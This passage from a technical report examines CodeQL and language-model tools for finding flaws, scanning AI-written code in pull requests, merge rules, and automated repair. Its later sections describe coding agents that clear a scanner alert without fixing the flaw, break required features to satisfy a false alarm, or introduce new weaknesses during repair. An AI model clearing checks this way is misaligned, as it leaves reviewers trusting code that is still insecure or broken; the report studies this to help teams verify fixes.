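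IRIS doesn't do variant analysis. *vEcho* (2026), which presents a rival system, argues that IRIS can't use a confirmed flaw to look for similar ones elsewhere in the program because it stops after checking the paths CodeQL reports. That describes IRIS's design fairly, though a person could still write a new query from anything IRIS finds.

### Generating rules with QLPro

QLPro has a language model write the queries as well as label the functions. The model first classifies each of the program's functions as a source, a sink or neither. Large programs have too many functions for a single request, so QLPro sends them in groups. Hu and colleagues noticed that the other functions in a group could influence the model's answer for a given function, so QLPro places each function in three different groups and accepts the majority answer.

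The model then pairs sources with sinks that could plausibly form an attack, such as a function that reads a web form and one that runs an SQL command. For each pair, one instance of the model writes a CodeQL query and QLPro tries to run it. If the query doesn't compile, another instance reads the error message and suggests a correction, and the first tries again.

The ten test projects produced 1,924 pairs. With two instances of Claude 3.7 in its extended reasoning mode, 91% of the queries compiled, compared with 75% with one. The number of flaws found rose from 29 to 41 out of 62. QLPro also reported six previously unknown flaws, two of which the developers had confirmed when the paper appeared.

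These results show that generated rules can find flaws that the standard queries miss. But a query can compile and still be wrong, and QLPro doesn't test its queries on a patched version of the program. Hu and colleagues also don't report how many false alarms the 1,749 working queries raised, so it isn't clear how many a reviewer would have to sort through.

### Writing whole queries with QLCoder

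QLCoder comes closest to automating the first three steps of variant analysis. It takes a published CVE, the vulnerable version of the program and the fix, and tries to write a query for that flaw, including the barriers and any extra steps in the flow of untrusted data.

QLCoder works in a loop of up to ten rounds. In each round, a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, can look up CodeQL documentation, sample queries and pieces of the program's syntax tree. It can also use CodeQL's language server, a program that helps people write queries in an editor, to complete a name or find an error. When the agent finishes a draft, QLCoder compiles it and runs it on both versions of the program. The agent then receives the number of matches, examples of wrong results and suggestions for the next draft.

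Wang and colleagues count a query as successful if it meets three conditions:

- It compiles and runs.
- On the vulnerable version, at least one reported path passes through the code that the fix changed.
- On the fixed version, no reported path passes through that code.

A successful query may still raise false alarms in other parts of the program. QLCoder succeeded for 94 of 176 CVEs, or 53.4%:

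| Type of flaw | CVEs | Successful queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 48 | 31 | 64.6% |
| Cross-site scripting | 36 | 18 | 50.0% |
| Code injection | 20 | 12 | 60.0% |
| Command injection | 12 | 7 | 58.3% |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 6 | 4 | 66.7% |
| XML external entity injection | 5 | 3 | 60.0% |
| All other types | 49 | 19 | 38.8% |

It did better on flaws with a clear path from source to sink. Both queries for SQL injection succeeded, but only one of the four queries for faulty authentication did. Faulty authentication means that a program fails to establish who a user is. Neither of the two queries for missing authorisation succeeded. The shop's invoice page has this type of flaw, since nothing checks whether the customer may see the invoice.

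Wang and colleagues compare QLCoder's 53.4% with 10% for Claude Code alone, but the two figures come from different sets of CVEs. They tested Claude Code alone on two sets of 20 CVEs, and it succeeded on 10% of each. QLCoder succeeded on 50% and 35% of the same sets. Its advantage is still large, though each CVE in sets this small changes the result by five percentage points.

In the set where QLCoder reached 50%, Claude Code alone also received feedback from running its queries, but that feedback wasn't enough by itself. Removing the documentation from QLCoder cut its success rate to 20%, and removing either the language server or the syntax tree examples cut it to 25%. CodeQL is a niche language, and the agent seems to have needed reliable information about it as well as the chance to correct its mistakes.

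Some of the older CVEs may also have been in the model's training data. QLCoder succeeded for 58% of CVEs from before 2025 and 46% of those from 2025. The difference is modest, and some of the 2025 CVEs predate the end of the model's training in March 2025. On average, each query took about an hour and cost $2.90.

A model sometimes gets better results by filling in a form than by writing the whole query. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, tested three methods on 20 questions about Java code, using another query tool, Joern. A model could write the query directly, call analysis tools step by step, or fill in a short form that ordinary software turned into a query. The form worked best. With the larger version of Qwen, an openly available model, it gave the right result 58% of the time, compared with 43% for direct writing and 25% for the step-by-step method. The models tested are weaker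 than today's best coding agents, which may have less trouble with the syntax. A form also limits what a query can express. In IRIS, similarly, the model supplies labels for a fixed query, whereas QLCoder can add a barrier nobody anticipated.

### What QLCoder's F1 score measures

Wang and colleagues compared all the tools on 130 CVEs. QLCoder's queries found 80% of these flaws, with an F1 score of 0.7. The standard CodeQL queries found 20%, with an F1 score of 0.073, and IRIS's queries found 35%. But QLCoder's agent was given each flaw and its fix, and each of its queries ran only on the program it was written for.

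The score therefore measures how well QLCoder can describe a known flaw. It doesn't measure how well the queries would find new flaws, or even the same flaw in another program. A query could score perfectly by matching function names that exist in only one project. A better test of variant analysis would be to write a query from one CVE and count the similar CVEs it finds in other projects, along with its false alarms.

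There is a little evidence that the queries can find variants of a known flaw. Wang and colleagues ran one query on other repositories and reported two previously unknown bugs in two projects. The result is promising, but one query isn't enough to establish a detection rate.

A query that works on only one program can still be useful for that program. Wang and colleagues suggest running such queries on every change to catch old flaws that return. If a coding agent rewrites a file and removes a fix without knowing why it was there, the query would raise an alert before the flaw reached production again.

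## Running the scan on AI-written code and acting on alerts

A scan covers only the code that exists when it runs. After CodeQL scans a page written by a coding agent, a colleague may edit the page, or another agent may change a function it uses. Whoever approves the release needs to know which version CodeQL scanned and what happened to the alerts.

### Where a scan can run

An agent's work normally reaches a project through a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another. A team can scan the code at four points:

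| When | What the scan covers | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| During generation | The unfinished file | An analysis after every line | Flaws that depend on other files or later lines |
| End of the agent's session | The agent's new code, inside its project | A longer session | Anything that people or agents change later |
| Pull request | The branch, again after each new set of changes | Computing time, and a licence for private projects | Alerts on lines that the pull request doesn't change |
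| Whole repository | All the code that CodeQL can extract | Sorting a long list of old alerts | The chance to stop the merge |

A scan during generation can catch a mistake before the model builds more code on top of it, but the tool has to be fast enough to run after every line. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ruled out CodeQL as too slow because it has to put the code in a database first. They used Semgrep instead, which matches rules against the source code.

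A scan at the end of a session lets the agent repair its finished changes before a person spends time on them. A scan of the pull request comes later and covers more. Pogorelec notes that it can catch problems introduced after the agent's own checks, including those in changes that reviewers make.

A scan of the whole repository is still necessary because two safe changes can be unsafe together. One agent might add a page that passes a customer's words to `find_products` while that function uses a parameterised command. On another branch, a second agent might rewrite `find_products` to join the text it receives into the command, while only fixed text reaches it. Neither branch contains a complete path from source to sink, but the merged program does. Old code can also produce new alerts when CodeQL gains a query or a library model. GitHub's *Code scanning alerts* explains that code scanning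 analyses the default branch periodically as well as during pull requests, so a team can learn of such alerts without waiting for the next change.

### GitHub's checks on coding agents

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly called Copilot coding agent, takes a written task, works on it in a temporary environment and opens a pull request. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* describes the checks the company added in October 2025. CodeQL scans the new code, a second tool compares newly added libraries with GitHub's list of known vulnerabilities, and a third looks for passwords and access keys that the agent has left in the code. A language model also reviews the code's quality. If any of these checks finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finishing the pull request and describes what it did in the summary.

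These checks come with every paid Copilot plan, but scanning the pull requests of a private project requires a separate security licence. A team without that licence can therefore have a CodeQL scan at the end of the agent's session but none afterwards.

In March 2026, GitHub began letting administrators switch off individual checks. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* gives the example of a project where CodeQL takes a long time. A month later, GitHub began running the checks in parallel, which cut the total time by 20%, according to its *Copilot cloud agent’s validation tools are now 20% faster*.

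In June 2026, GitHub extended the security checks to agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* explains that the checks are on by default and follow the repository's Copilot settings. So if an administrator switched CodeQL off in March to make Copilot faster, code from Claude and Codex also skips that scan. The change applies to agents that work directly in a GitHub repository. If a developer runs an agent on a laptop and uploads the result, CodeQL may not scan the code until the pull request.

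GitHub says the checks prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" between October 2025 and June 2026. That is a small number for a feature included in every paid Copilot plan. It could mean that the agents introduce few flaws of the kinds CodeQL recognises, or that the checks miss many.

For the shop's search page, the agent would receive an alert on line 11 and would probably switch to a parameterised command. But its repair may fail, and a pull request can arrive with the alert still open. The agent writes the summary itself, so the reviewer should compare it with the session record. GitHub's *Application card* says that each of the agent's commits, or saved sets of changes, links to that record. It also tells users to review and test everything the agent produces before merging it.

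A pull request from an agent may show no alerts because nobody has started the scan. Many projects run their scans and tests as GitHub Actions workflows, and Microsoft's *Customizing, extending, and validating the Copilot coding agent* notes that these won't run on an agent's pull request until someone clicks the approval button. By default, GitHub requires this approval from a person with write access because a workflow can have access to passwords and to the repository, which an agent's unreviewed code could misuse. The reviewer should check for changes to the workflow files before approving the run, and confirm that the scan has finished on the latest commit before merging.

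### Which alerts can block a merge

GitHub reports the scan of a pull request as a check that passes or fails. GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests* explains that the check fails by default if it finds a problem rated error, critical or high. If it finds only problems with lower ratings, it reports them as warnings or notes and passes. A failed check blocks the merge only if the project's rules require the check to pass.

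An administrator can also create a ruleset, a list of conditions for changing a branch. Under GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection*, a ruleset can block a merge in three situations:

- A required tool has raised an alert at or above the chosen severity.
- The tool's analysis is still running.
- Nobody has configured the tool for that repository.

GitHub treats findings from its AI-based scan as advice, so they never block a merge. The ruleset also doesn't apply to groups of changes in a merge queue, which combines several pull requests in order, or to library updates from GitHub's Dependabot tool that go through the standard scan.

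A pull request shows an alert only if the alert lies entirely within the lines that the pull request adds or changes. This matters a great deal for agents, which often write new pages that call old functions. Suppose the shop's `search_page` used to accept only words from a fixed list, and an agent removes that restriction. The customer's words now flow through `find_products` to the call to `execute` in a third file. CodeQL can find the whole path, but the shop's query reports it at the sink, the call to `execute`, which the agent didn't change. The pull request therefore shows no alert, and the merge can go ahead. The reviewer can still find the alert in the full list for the branch, which GitHub links from the check's results.

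### Choosing the queries and the severity threshold

Both of GitHub's built-in security suites work with the standard setup. According to GitHub, a company needs the advanced setup to run its own queries, such as one written for a flaw it has already had, on every pull request.

A ruleset has one threshold for ordinary alerts and another for security alerts. For security alerts, GitHub offers "none", "critical", "high or higher", "medium or higher" and "all". To rate a query's severity, the CodeQL team collects the CVEs that share its CWE and looks up their scores on the industry's ten-point severity scale. The rating is the 75th percentile, the score that three quarters of those CVEs don't exceed. The rating therefore describes how serious such flaws usually are, regardless of what the scanned program does.

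CodeQL's SQL injection query for Python is rated 8.8, and the "critical" band starts at 9, so a team that blocked only critical alerts would let the shop's search page through. The shop's own version of the query has the severity "error" but no security rating, so only the threshold for ordinary alerts applies to it. If that threshold is "none", the query can raise an alert but can't block the merge.

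The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses the "high" threshold. Its *Code Scanning Policy* requires every repository in a supported language to run CodeQL on pull requests to the default branch. Teams must fix new high and critical alerts before merging and justify any alert they dismiss without a fix. A ruleset enforces these requirements. The policy also seems a sensible starting point for AI-written code. A stricter threshold would send a repair agent more false alarms, which can lead it to damage working code, even if the agent's repairs seem to take little effort.

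### Old alerts, failed scans and disabled checks

A project that starts scanning late may have hundreds of alerts in code that is already in use. Blocking every merge until someone has cleared them would stop all other work, so teams usually block only merges that add new alerts and work through the old ones separately. Someone with write access can fix each old alert or dismiss it with a reason, such as that the code runs only in tests. GitHub warns that the reason chosen may affect whether a query remains in future scans.

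An agent can turn an old, harmless alert into a serious one. The shop's staff might have dismissed an alert on an internal reporting function because only employees could reach it. If an agent then builds a public page that calls the function, an attacker can reach it too. GitHub groups several paths to the same unsafe operation under one alert, so the new path may be added to the dismissed alert instead of raising a new one. When an agent's code calls older functions, the reviewer should reread the dismissed alerts in those functions.

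A scan can also fail if an agent's changes break the build in a language such as Java or C++. The failure appears as a separate check for each language. GitHub lists three situations in which a ruleset can block a merge, and a failed analysis isn't one of them, so a cautious team should also require the analysis check to pass.

Administrators can switch off the agent's checks to save time or avoid conflicts with another security product, and creating a ruleset doesn't switch code scanning on. Someone responsible for 300 repositories can't easily inspect each settings page, but a script can read the settings through the API described in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Copilot cloud agent repository management*. By default, `codeql` is set to `true`, as are the checks for libraries, passwords and code quality. A nightly script could report any repository where the `codeql` value has changed.

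### Giving alerts to a model while it writes

Lunghi and colleagues measured what happens when a model receives alerts as it writes. They gave programming tasks in Python to three openly available models: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the larger Qwen2.5-72B, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three. The tasks came from three benchmarks, which differ in how well the analysers' alerts match real flaws:

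- **SecEvalPlus** has 140 tasks with security tests. Analysers rarely raise an alert on the answers, although most of them are insecure.
- **BaxBench** supplied 84 tasks that each ask for a small web server. The benchmark's software starts each server and attacks it. The most common alert contradicts the task.
- **RiskyPy** has 73 tasks, which its creators kept only if an analyser raised an alert on a model's answer. A language model, GPT-5.1, judges whether each program works and whether it is secure.

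None of the benchmarks relies on the guiding analysers to decide whether a program is secure. If they did, a method that tries to satisfy an analyser would look good because the same analyser marked its output. The RiskyPy judge is imperfect. On a sample of 50 programs, it agreed with one human expert 74% of the time and with another 72% of the time, though the two experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

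The researchers devised two ways to guide the model. In the first, Steering, Semgrep runs each time the model completes a line, if the unfinished code can be parsed. If Semgrep raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the model's instructions, and has the model continue from there. If the same alert returns, the model starts the program again from the beginning. The software goes back at most five times. The second method, Comment, leaves the instructions unchanged and inserts a promise to avoid the problem as a comment in the code.

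They compared these with three existing methods that revise a complete program. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its own work without any analyser. In FDSP, the model receives a report from Bandit, an analyser that checks the syntax tree of Python code for risky patterns, and tries several repairs. PromSec uses a second neural network to suggest changes and uses Bandit only to score them.

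The best results came from DeepSeek on RiskyPy:

| Method | Works | Secure | Works and is secure | Works and has no alerts | Output, compared with no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9 times |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7 times |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8 times |
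| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 times |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 59.4% | 44.7% | 8.2% | 24.1 times |

Steering raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, while using 1.7 times the usual number of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces and users pay for. Across all models and benchmarks, the two methods that guide the model during generation used 0.9 to 1.9 times the usual number, while the others used up to 24.1 times. Steering saves tokens because the model rewrites only part of the program.

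Steering made the code more secure, but the share of programs that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. Self-Refine reached nearly the same combined rate without an analyser, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model reconsider its code. Although Steering saved tokens, it took 9.6 times as long as the 2 seconds DeepSeek normally needed to write a RiskyPy program, because Semgrep had to run after every line.

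No method helped on all three benchmarks. On SecEvalPlus, Steering raised DeepSeek's combined rate only from 31.4% to 34.8%, which could be due to chance. The analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure programs there, so the model rarely received guidance. On BaxBench, Steering lowered the rate from 38.9% to 28.6%. Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any method on any benchmark.

The results also depended on the kind of repair. One Semgrep rule flags Python's standard XML parser. The repair is to replace it with a safer parser, which usually means changing a name or two. For these alerts, DeepSeek produced a secure, working program in 30 of 99 cases and broke the program in 2. Another rule flags `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code. Removing `eval` can mean redesigning part of the program. DeepSeek succeeded in 21 of 33 cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B succeeded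 in 2 of 63 and broke 23. A team that uses a weaker model should probably send it only alerts with simple repairs.

### When a model follows a wrong alert

The BaxBench tasks require each server to accept connections from other machines, so the server is set to listen on the address `0.0.0.0`. Semgrep has a rule against this address because it can expose a private service to a network. The alert was a false alarm in these tasks, and the instructions told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task.

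In 79 of the 83 cases where the rule fired and the unguided program had worked, the models still followed the alert and removed the required address. Two of the three models removed it every time. Without the address, the server typically accepted connections only from its own machine, so customers could not have reached it.

False alarms can do more harm when a model acts on them than when people ignore them, because the model may change correct code and the damage can stay hidden until the program goes into use. Lunghi and colleagues therefore recommend removing alerts that conflict with the specification before the model receives them. For the shop, that might mean switching off the address rule for any project that has to serve the public.

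The models didn't always remove what an alert flagged. Another rule flags requests to web addresses that the program works out while running, which many RiskyPy tasks require, and DeepSeek kept such requests in about half of the cases. The models also couldn't run their programs in the study, whereas Copilot's agent runs the project's tests. A test that connects from another machine would reveal the broken server. The three models are also weaker than the best current coding agents, so 79 of 83 is stronger evidence that the problem exists than of how often it will occur.

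### Why a cleared alert is weak proof of a fix

An alert disappears when the code no longer matches the query. A real repair is one way to achieve that. The table shows what the shop's own query would report after four changes that an agent might make to the search page:

| Change | Alert | SQL injection | Search works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a parameterised command | gone | gone | yes |
| Pass `term` through `shoptext.tidy`, which has no library model | gone | still there | yes |
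| Ignore `term` and return every product | gone | gone | no |
| Reject any search that contains a quotation mark | still there | gone | not for "chef's knife" |

An agent that aimed only to clear the alert could stop after any of the first three changes, though only one of them, the parameterised command, is a good repair. The fourth change removes the vulnerability, but the query doesn't treat the check as a barrier, so the alert would remain and the agent would keep changing code that was already safe.

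Lunghi and colleagues measured how far the two standards differ. On RiskyPy, they compared four methods that use an analyser's alerts (Comment, Steering, and FDSP with either Bandit or Semgrep) with unguided generation. They used three models, for 12 comparisons in total. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points, but the share of working programs that the independent judge considered secure rose significantly in only 2, both with DeepSeek.

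With Comment, DeepSeek's rate of working, secure programs fell from 52.5% to 45.7%. Counting alerts alone would have suggested an improvement, because its rate of working programs without alerts rose from 10.0% to 22.4%.

False alarms explain part of the difference. On RiskyPy, the judge considered 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs secure, so removing their alerts couldn't make them safer. In 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases where a Semgrep rule interrupted Steering, the program lost its alert but stayed insecure. The model may have rewritten the flaw in a form Semgrep didn't detect in some of these cases, or the program may have had a second flaw that Semgrep never found. Other programs stopped working. On BaxBench, Steering cut the share of DeepSeek's programs with a Semgrep alert from 34.1% to 3.6%, but the share that worked and had no alerts rose only from 43.3% to 44.8%.

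These figures come from Semgrep and Bandit. CodeQL follows data more precisely, so it may catch a change that gets past a simple pattern. But the change to `shoptext.tidy` would get past CodeQL too, and CodeQL can't check whether the search still works.

### Repairing code after a scan

Repair can also begin after the program is complete. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tested two versions of this process on four of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model wrote Python programs for 26 tasks, each tending to produce one of nine types of weakness, including SQL injection. CodeQL and Bandit scanned each program while another instance of the same model reviewed it. Surikov's software added background to the review, such as real CVEs of the same type and advice on secure Python. The model then repaired its program once, and both analysers scanned it again.

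In one version, the model received only the review and its background. In the other, it also received the alerts from CodeQL and Bandit. Surikov ran each version ten times per model and counted the average number of alerts per program:

| Model | Before repair | After repair, without the analysers' alerts | After repair, with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
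| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Overall, alerts fell by 42% when the model didn't receive them and by 57% when it did. The 42% is more convincing because the model repaired its program without knowing what the analysers had found. The additional fall is hard to interpret because CodeQL and Bandit supplied the alerts and also measured the result, an arrangement that produced flattering figures in the study by Lunghi and colleagues. Surikov also didn't test whether the repaired programs worked, so some alerts may have disappeared because the repair removed a feature.

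The second scan found that 15% to 22% of repairs, depending on the model and version, introduced at least one new type of alert, which a check of the original alert alone would have missed. Even when the models had the analysers' alerts to work from, between a quarter and a third of the programs still had at least one alert after the repair. Surikov's process stopped after one repair, so it doesn't show how many of these a second attempt would have cleared.

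GitHub sells a repair service that does make further attempts, described in its *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026). A developer assigns an alert to Copilot, which reads the relevant files, writes a fix and reruns the analysis. If the alert is still there, Copilot tries again. Once the alert closes, it opens a draft pull request that explains the fix and how Copilot checked it. Writing the fix typically takes two to four minutes. A developer can also select several alerts for Copilot to fix together, which could help a team with many old alerts.

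The service became generally available to GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers on October 15, 2026, according to *Agentic autofix GitHub* (Blanco, 2026). It requires a security licence and a Copilot licence, and each fix uses paid credits. *GitHub Brings AI Security Scanning to Pull Requests CodeQL Can’t Cover* (Smith, 2026) lists that use of credits among the reasons teams still need clear rules for reviewing AI findings and fixes. An older feature, Copilot Autofix, suggests a change directly on a pull request. It covers only some of CodeQL's queries, and GitHub leaves developers to test the suggestion and confirm that the alert has gone.

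Agentic autofix has some advantages over Surikov's process. It works inside the whole project, so it can repair a function in one file and the code that calls it in another, and a person has to accept its draft. But it uses the same analysis that raised the alert to determine when the repair is finished, so all three changes that clear the alert on the search page could pass. GitHub's announcement gives no figure for how many fixes remove the flaw or keep the program working.

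The draft's reviewer should start with the changed lines and work out why the alert closed. A good repair of the search page uses a parameterised command. If the path now ends at an unfamiliar function, the reviewer should read that function or add a library model for it, then scan again. The reviewer should then test the page with two searches. A search for "chef's knife" should find the knife, and the search that once returned the customers' email addresses should find no products.

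## What the scans find and miss in AI-written code

Carefully reviewing every alert doesn't reveal the flaws that the scan missed. Many researchers have scanned AI-written code and counted the alerts, but far fewer have read the same code by hand to find what the scan missed.

### How often scans flag AI-written code

The best known early study is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), in which Pearce and colleagues tested an early version of GitHub Copilot. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports that the study used 89 programming scenarios covering 18 CWEs and found vulnerabilities in 40% of Copilot's suggestions. Shahid and colleagues note that it used CodeQL and manual inspection. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reports that a replication with a later version of Copilot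 found about 27%.

Pearce and colleagues chose tasks in which a flaw was likely, while Schreiber and Tippe scanned code that people had already put in public projects. They collected 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files in February 2024 and dropped 586 in which the search words appeared outside a comment. Of the remaining 7,117 files, 861 (12.1%) had at least one CodeQL finding with a CWE. For ChatGPT's files, the rate was 16% in Python, 9% in JavaScript and 2.5% in TypeScript. In total, the researchers counted 4,241 CWE instances of 77 types.

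Some of those findings may concern code that a person wrote. A comment that credits ChatGPT rarely marks where its code ends, so Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written. The median distance from the comment to the first security finding was 43 lines. People who credit an AI tool in a comment may also differ from other people who use one. For example, many of them may be students.

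Several 2026 comparisons ran CodeQL on code that models wrote for the researchers. Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, gave three openly available models the same 150 tasks in three languages. CodeQL's default suite flagged 174 of the 450 Python programs (39%), 32 of the 386 Java programs it could analyse (8%) and 5 of the 442 C programs (1%).

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues asked five models, the newest being GPT-5, to complete ten unfinished programs in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. Each program gave the model a chance to make one particular mistake. Depending on the model and language, 40% to 90% of the answers contained at least one weakness. JavaScript had the highest rates and Go the lowest.

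*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) reports the highest figures. The researchers gave 81 Python tasks to seven AI tools from around 2024, then checked the answers with CodeQL for some types of weakness and GPT-4o for others. CodeQL or GPT-4o reported a vulnerability in 73% of Amazon CodeWhisperer's answers and in 85% to 90% of the answers from each of the other six tools.

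The security company Veracode publishes figures for newer models. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models and four rounds of tests, so about 44% of the tasks produced a vulnerability. In the latest round, 11 new models attempted 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 did best with 68%, and six models scored between 50% and 53% (Veracode, *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, 2026). By the end of October, Claude and GPT-6 models led the ranking, but *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes progress as slow.

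Veracode produced these figures, presumably with its own analyser, and it sells the kind of testing that they make look necessary. Pass rates also vary widely by type of flaw. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) lists about 83% for SQL injection and 87% for cryptography, but only 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection, in which an attacker adds false entries to a program's log. Veracode tests only four types of flaw, so replacing one could change the average substantially. Underhill also gives averages of 51% to 53% for small, medium and large models. These averages are all below the overall 56%, so they must come from a different set of models.

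| Study | Code | How the researchers looked for flaws | Share with a reported flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Tippe | Files in public projects | CodeQL, `security-and-quality` suite | 12% |
| Cicalese and colleagues | Answers to 150 risky tasks | CodeQL, default suite | Python 39%, Java 8%, C 1% |
| Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues | Completions of 10 risky programs | CodeQL, a script for Go and a manual check | 40% to 90% |
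| Morkonda and colleagues | Answers to 81 risky Python tasks | CodeQL and GPT-4o | 73% to 90% |
| Veracode | Answers to 80 tasks | The company's own tests | 44% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Most of the studies used tasks where security flaws are likely. If the task is to write a page that opens whichever file the user names, the code will have a path traversal flaw unless the model adds a check. Much of an ordinary program, such as the code that arranges a page or adds up prices, has no place for that mistake. Rates of 40% to 90% therefore apply to risky tasks, and the rate for all the files a coding agent writes should be much lower.

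Small changes in a task's wording also affect how often scans flag the resulting code. Cicalese and colleagues removed one phrase at a time from their 150 tasks, which produced 4,320 variants. The share of flagged Python programs rose from 39% to 43%. When the missing phrase came from the sixth sentence, CodeQL flagged between 86% and 100% of the programs, but only long task descriptions have a sixth sentence, and those tasks may have been riskier from the start.

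Scanning short answers without a surrounding project can raise or lower the rate. It rises when a model writes a placeholder such as `your_password`, which counts as a hard-coded password even though the developer has to replace it before the program will work. Hard-coded passwords and other credentials made up 7% of the weaknesses that Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues found in Python and 28% of those in Java. The rate falls when an answer receives its input as a function argument, because a taint query then has no source to start from. It can also fall when code doesn't build. CodeQL could analyse only 87% of the Java variants that Cicalese and colleagues tested. They call this figure the failure rate, but their table shows that it's the success rate.

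The choice of queries can affect a scan's results more than the code does. In the study by Morkonda and colleagues, CodeQL produced 559 findings, 381 of them about the exposure of sensitive information. About 69% of those 381, or nearly half of all the findings, came from one setting, `debug=True`, which starts a Flask program in debug mode. This is a serious mistake in a public website because debug mode can let a visitor run code on the server, but a developer can correct it by changing one word. CodeWhisperer never used the setting, which helps explain why its rate was lower.

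Some findings aren't flaws. More than 40% of the weaknesses that Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues counted in JavaScript and in Java were "untrusted data to external API". These findings seem to come from the CodeQL query that helps people find missing library models. In the paper's own Java example, the flagged line safely passes a user's email address to a parameterised database command.

CWE counts can also overstate the number of separate mistakes, because one alert can carry several CWE labels. Shahid and colleagues report identical counts for four CWEs for unsafe file paths in every set of programs they scanned, probably because each mistake received all four labels. The 4,241 instances that Schreiber and Tippe counted may therefore represent fewer mistakes.

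The 1% rate for C probably reflects what CodeQL's default queries look for in short C programs more than the safety of those programs. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues cite an earlier study of nine models in which at least 62% of the generated C code was vulnerable. When Shahid and colleagues scanned C and C++ answers with CodeQL's extended suite, they found 44 unchecked function results in GPT-3.5's answers to 84 tasks alone. The models and tasks also differed, so the choice of query suite can't explain the whole gap.

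### Checking CodeQL against code labelled by hand

All of these rates depend on what the scanner can find. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) surveyed nine studies of AI-generated code from 2025 and found that five used CodeQL to judge it. Some of the researchers reviewed the alerts by hand and discarded the false ones. This review improves precision but can't reveal a flaw that produced no alert.

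Firouzi and Ghafari therefore had people label the code first. They took 108 Python tasks, each designed to provoke one CWE from a list of the 25 most dangerous, with ten answers per task from GPT-4o, which had criticised and rewritten each answer before submitting it. A trained reviewer read all 1,080 answers and decided whether each contained the weakness its task was meant to provoke. A second reviewer independently labelled one answer per task, and the two agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

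The reviewers judged 39% of the answers vulnerable. CodeQL's recall was 0.34 and its precision 0.67, which is enough to work out roughly what happened to each group:

1. 39% of 1,080 is about 421 vulnerable answers.
2. CodeQL caught 34% of these, or about 143, and missed the other 278.
3. The 143 correct alerts were 67% of all alerts, so CodeQL flagged about 213 answers, 70 of them wrongly.
4. That leaves 867 answers with a clean scan. Of these, 278 were vulnerable, or 32%.

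So before the scan, a randomly chosen answer had a 39% chance of being vulnerable. After a clean scan, the chance was still 32%.

These tasks invite flaws, so the starting rate in an ordinary project is likely to be lower. Suppose that only 12% of the answers were vulnerable, close to the share of public files that Schreiber and Tippe's scan flagged. The calculation below is only an illustration. It assumes that CodeQL would still catch 34% of vulnerable answers and wrongly flag the same share of safe ones, about 11%:

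| | Hand-labelled answers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Vulnerable | 421 (39%) | 130 (12%) |
| Caught | 143 | 44 |
| Missed | 278 | 86 |
| False alarms | 70 | 101 |
| Clean scans | 867 | 935 |
| Clean scans that are still vulnerable | 32% | 9% |
| Alerts that are right | 67% | 30% |

In the illustration, 9% of the answers with a clean scan are still vulnerable. This is much lower than 32%, but nearly all of the difference is because fewer answers were vulnerable before the scan. The scan itself lowers the risk only from 12% to 9%. Precision also falls from 67% to 30%, because there are more safe answers to flag by mistake and fewer vulnerable ones to catch.

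The general formula uses the share of vulnerable code before the scan, *p*, the recall, *R*, and the share of safe code that the scan wrongly flags, *f*:

$$\text{share of clean code that is vulnerable} = \frac{p(1-R)}{p(1-R) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

At these error rates, a clean scan multiplies the odds of a vulnerability by about 0.74, whatever the odds were before. If CodeQL's recall were 0.9 instead of 0.34, a clean scan would lower the risk in the labelled answers from 39% to about 7%.

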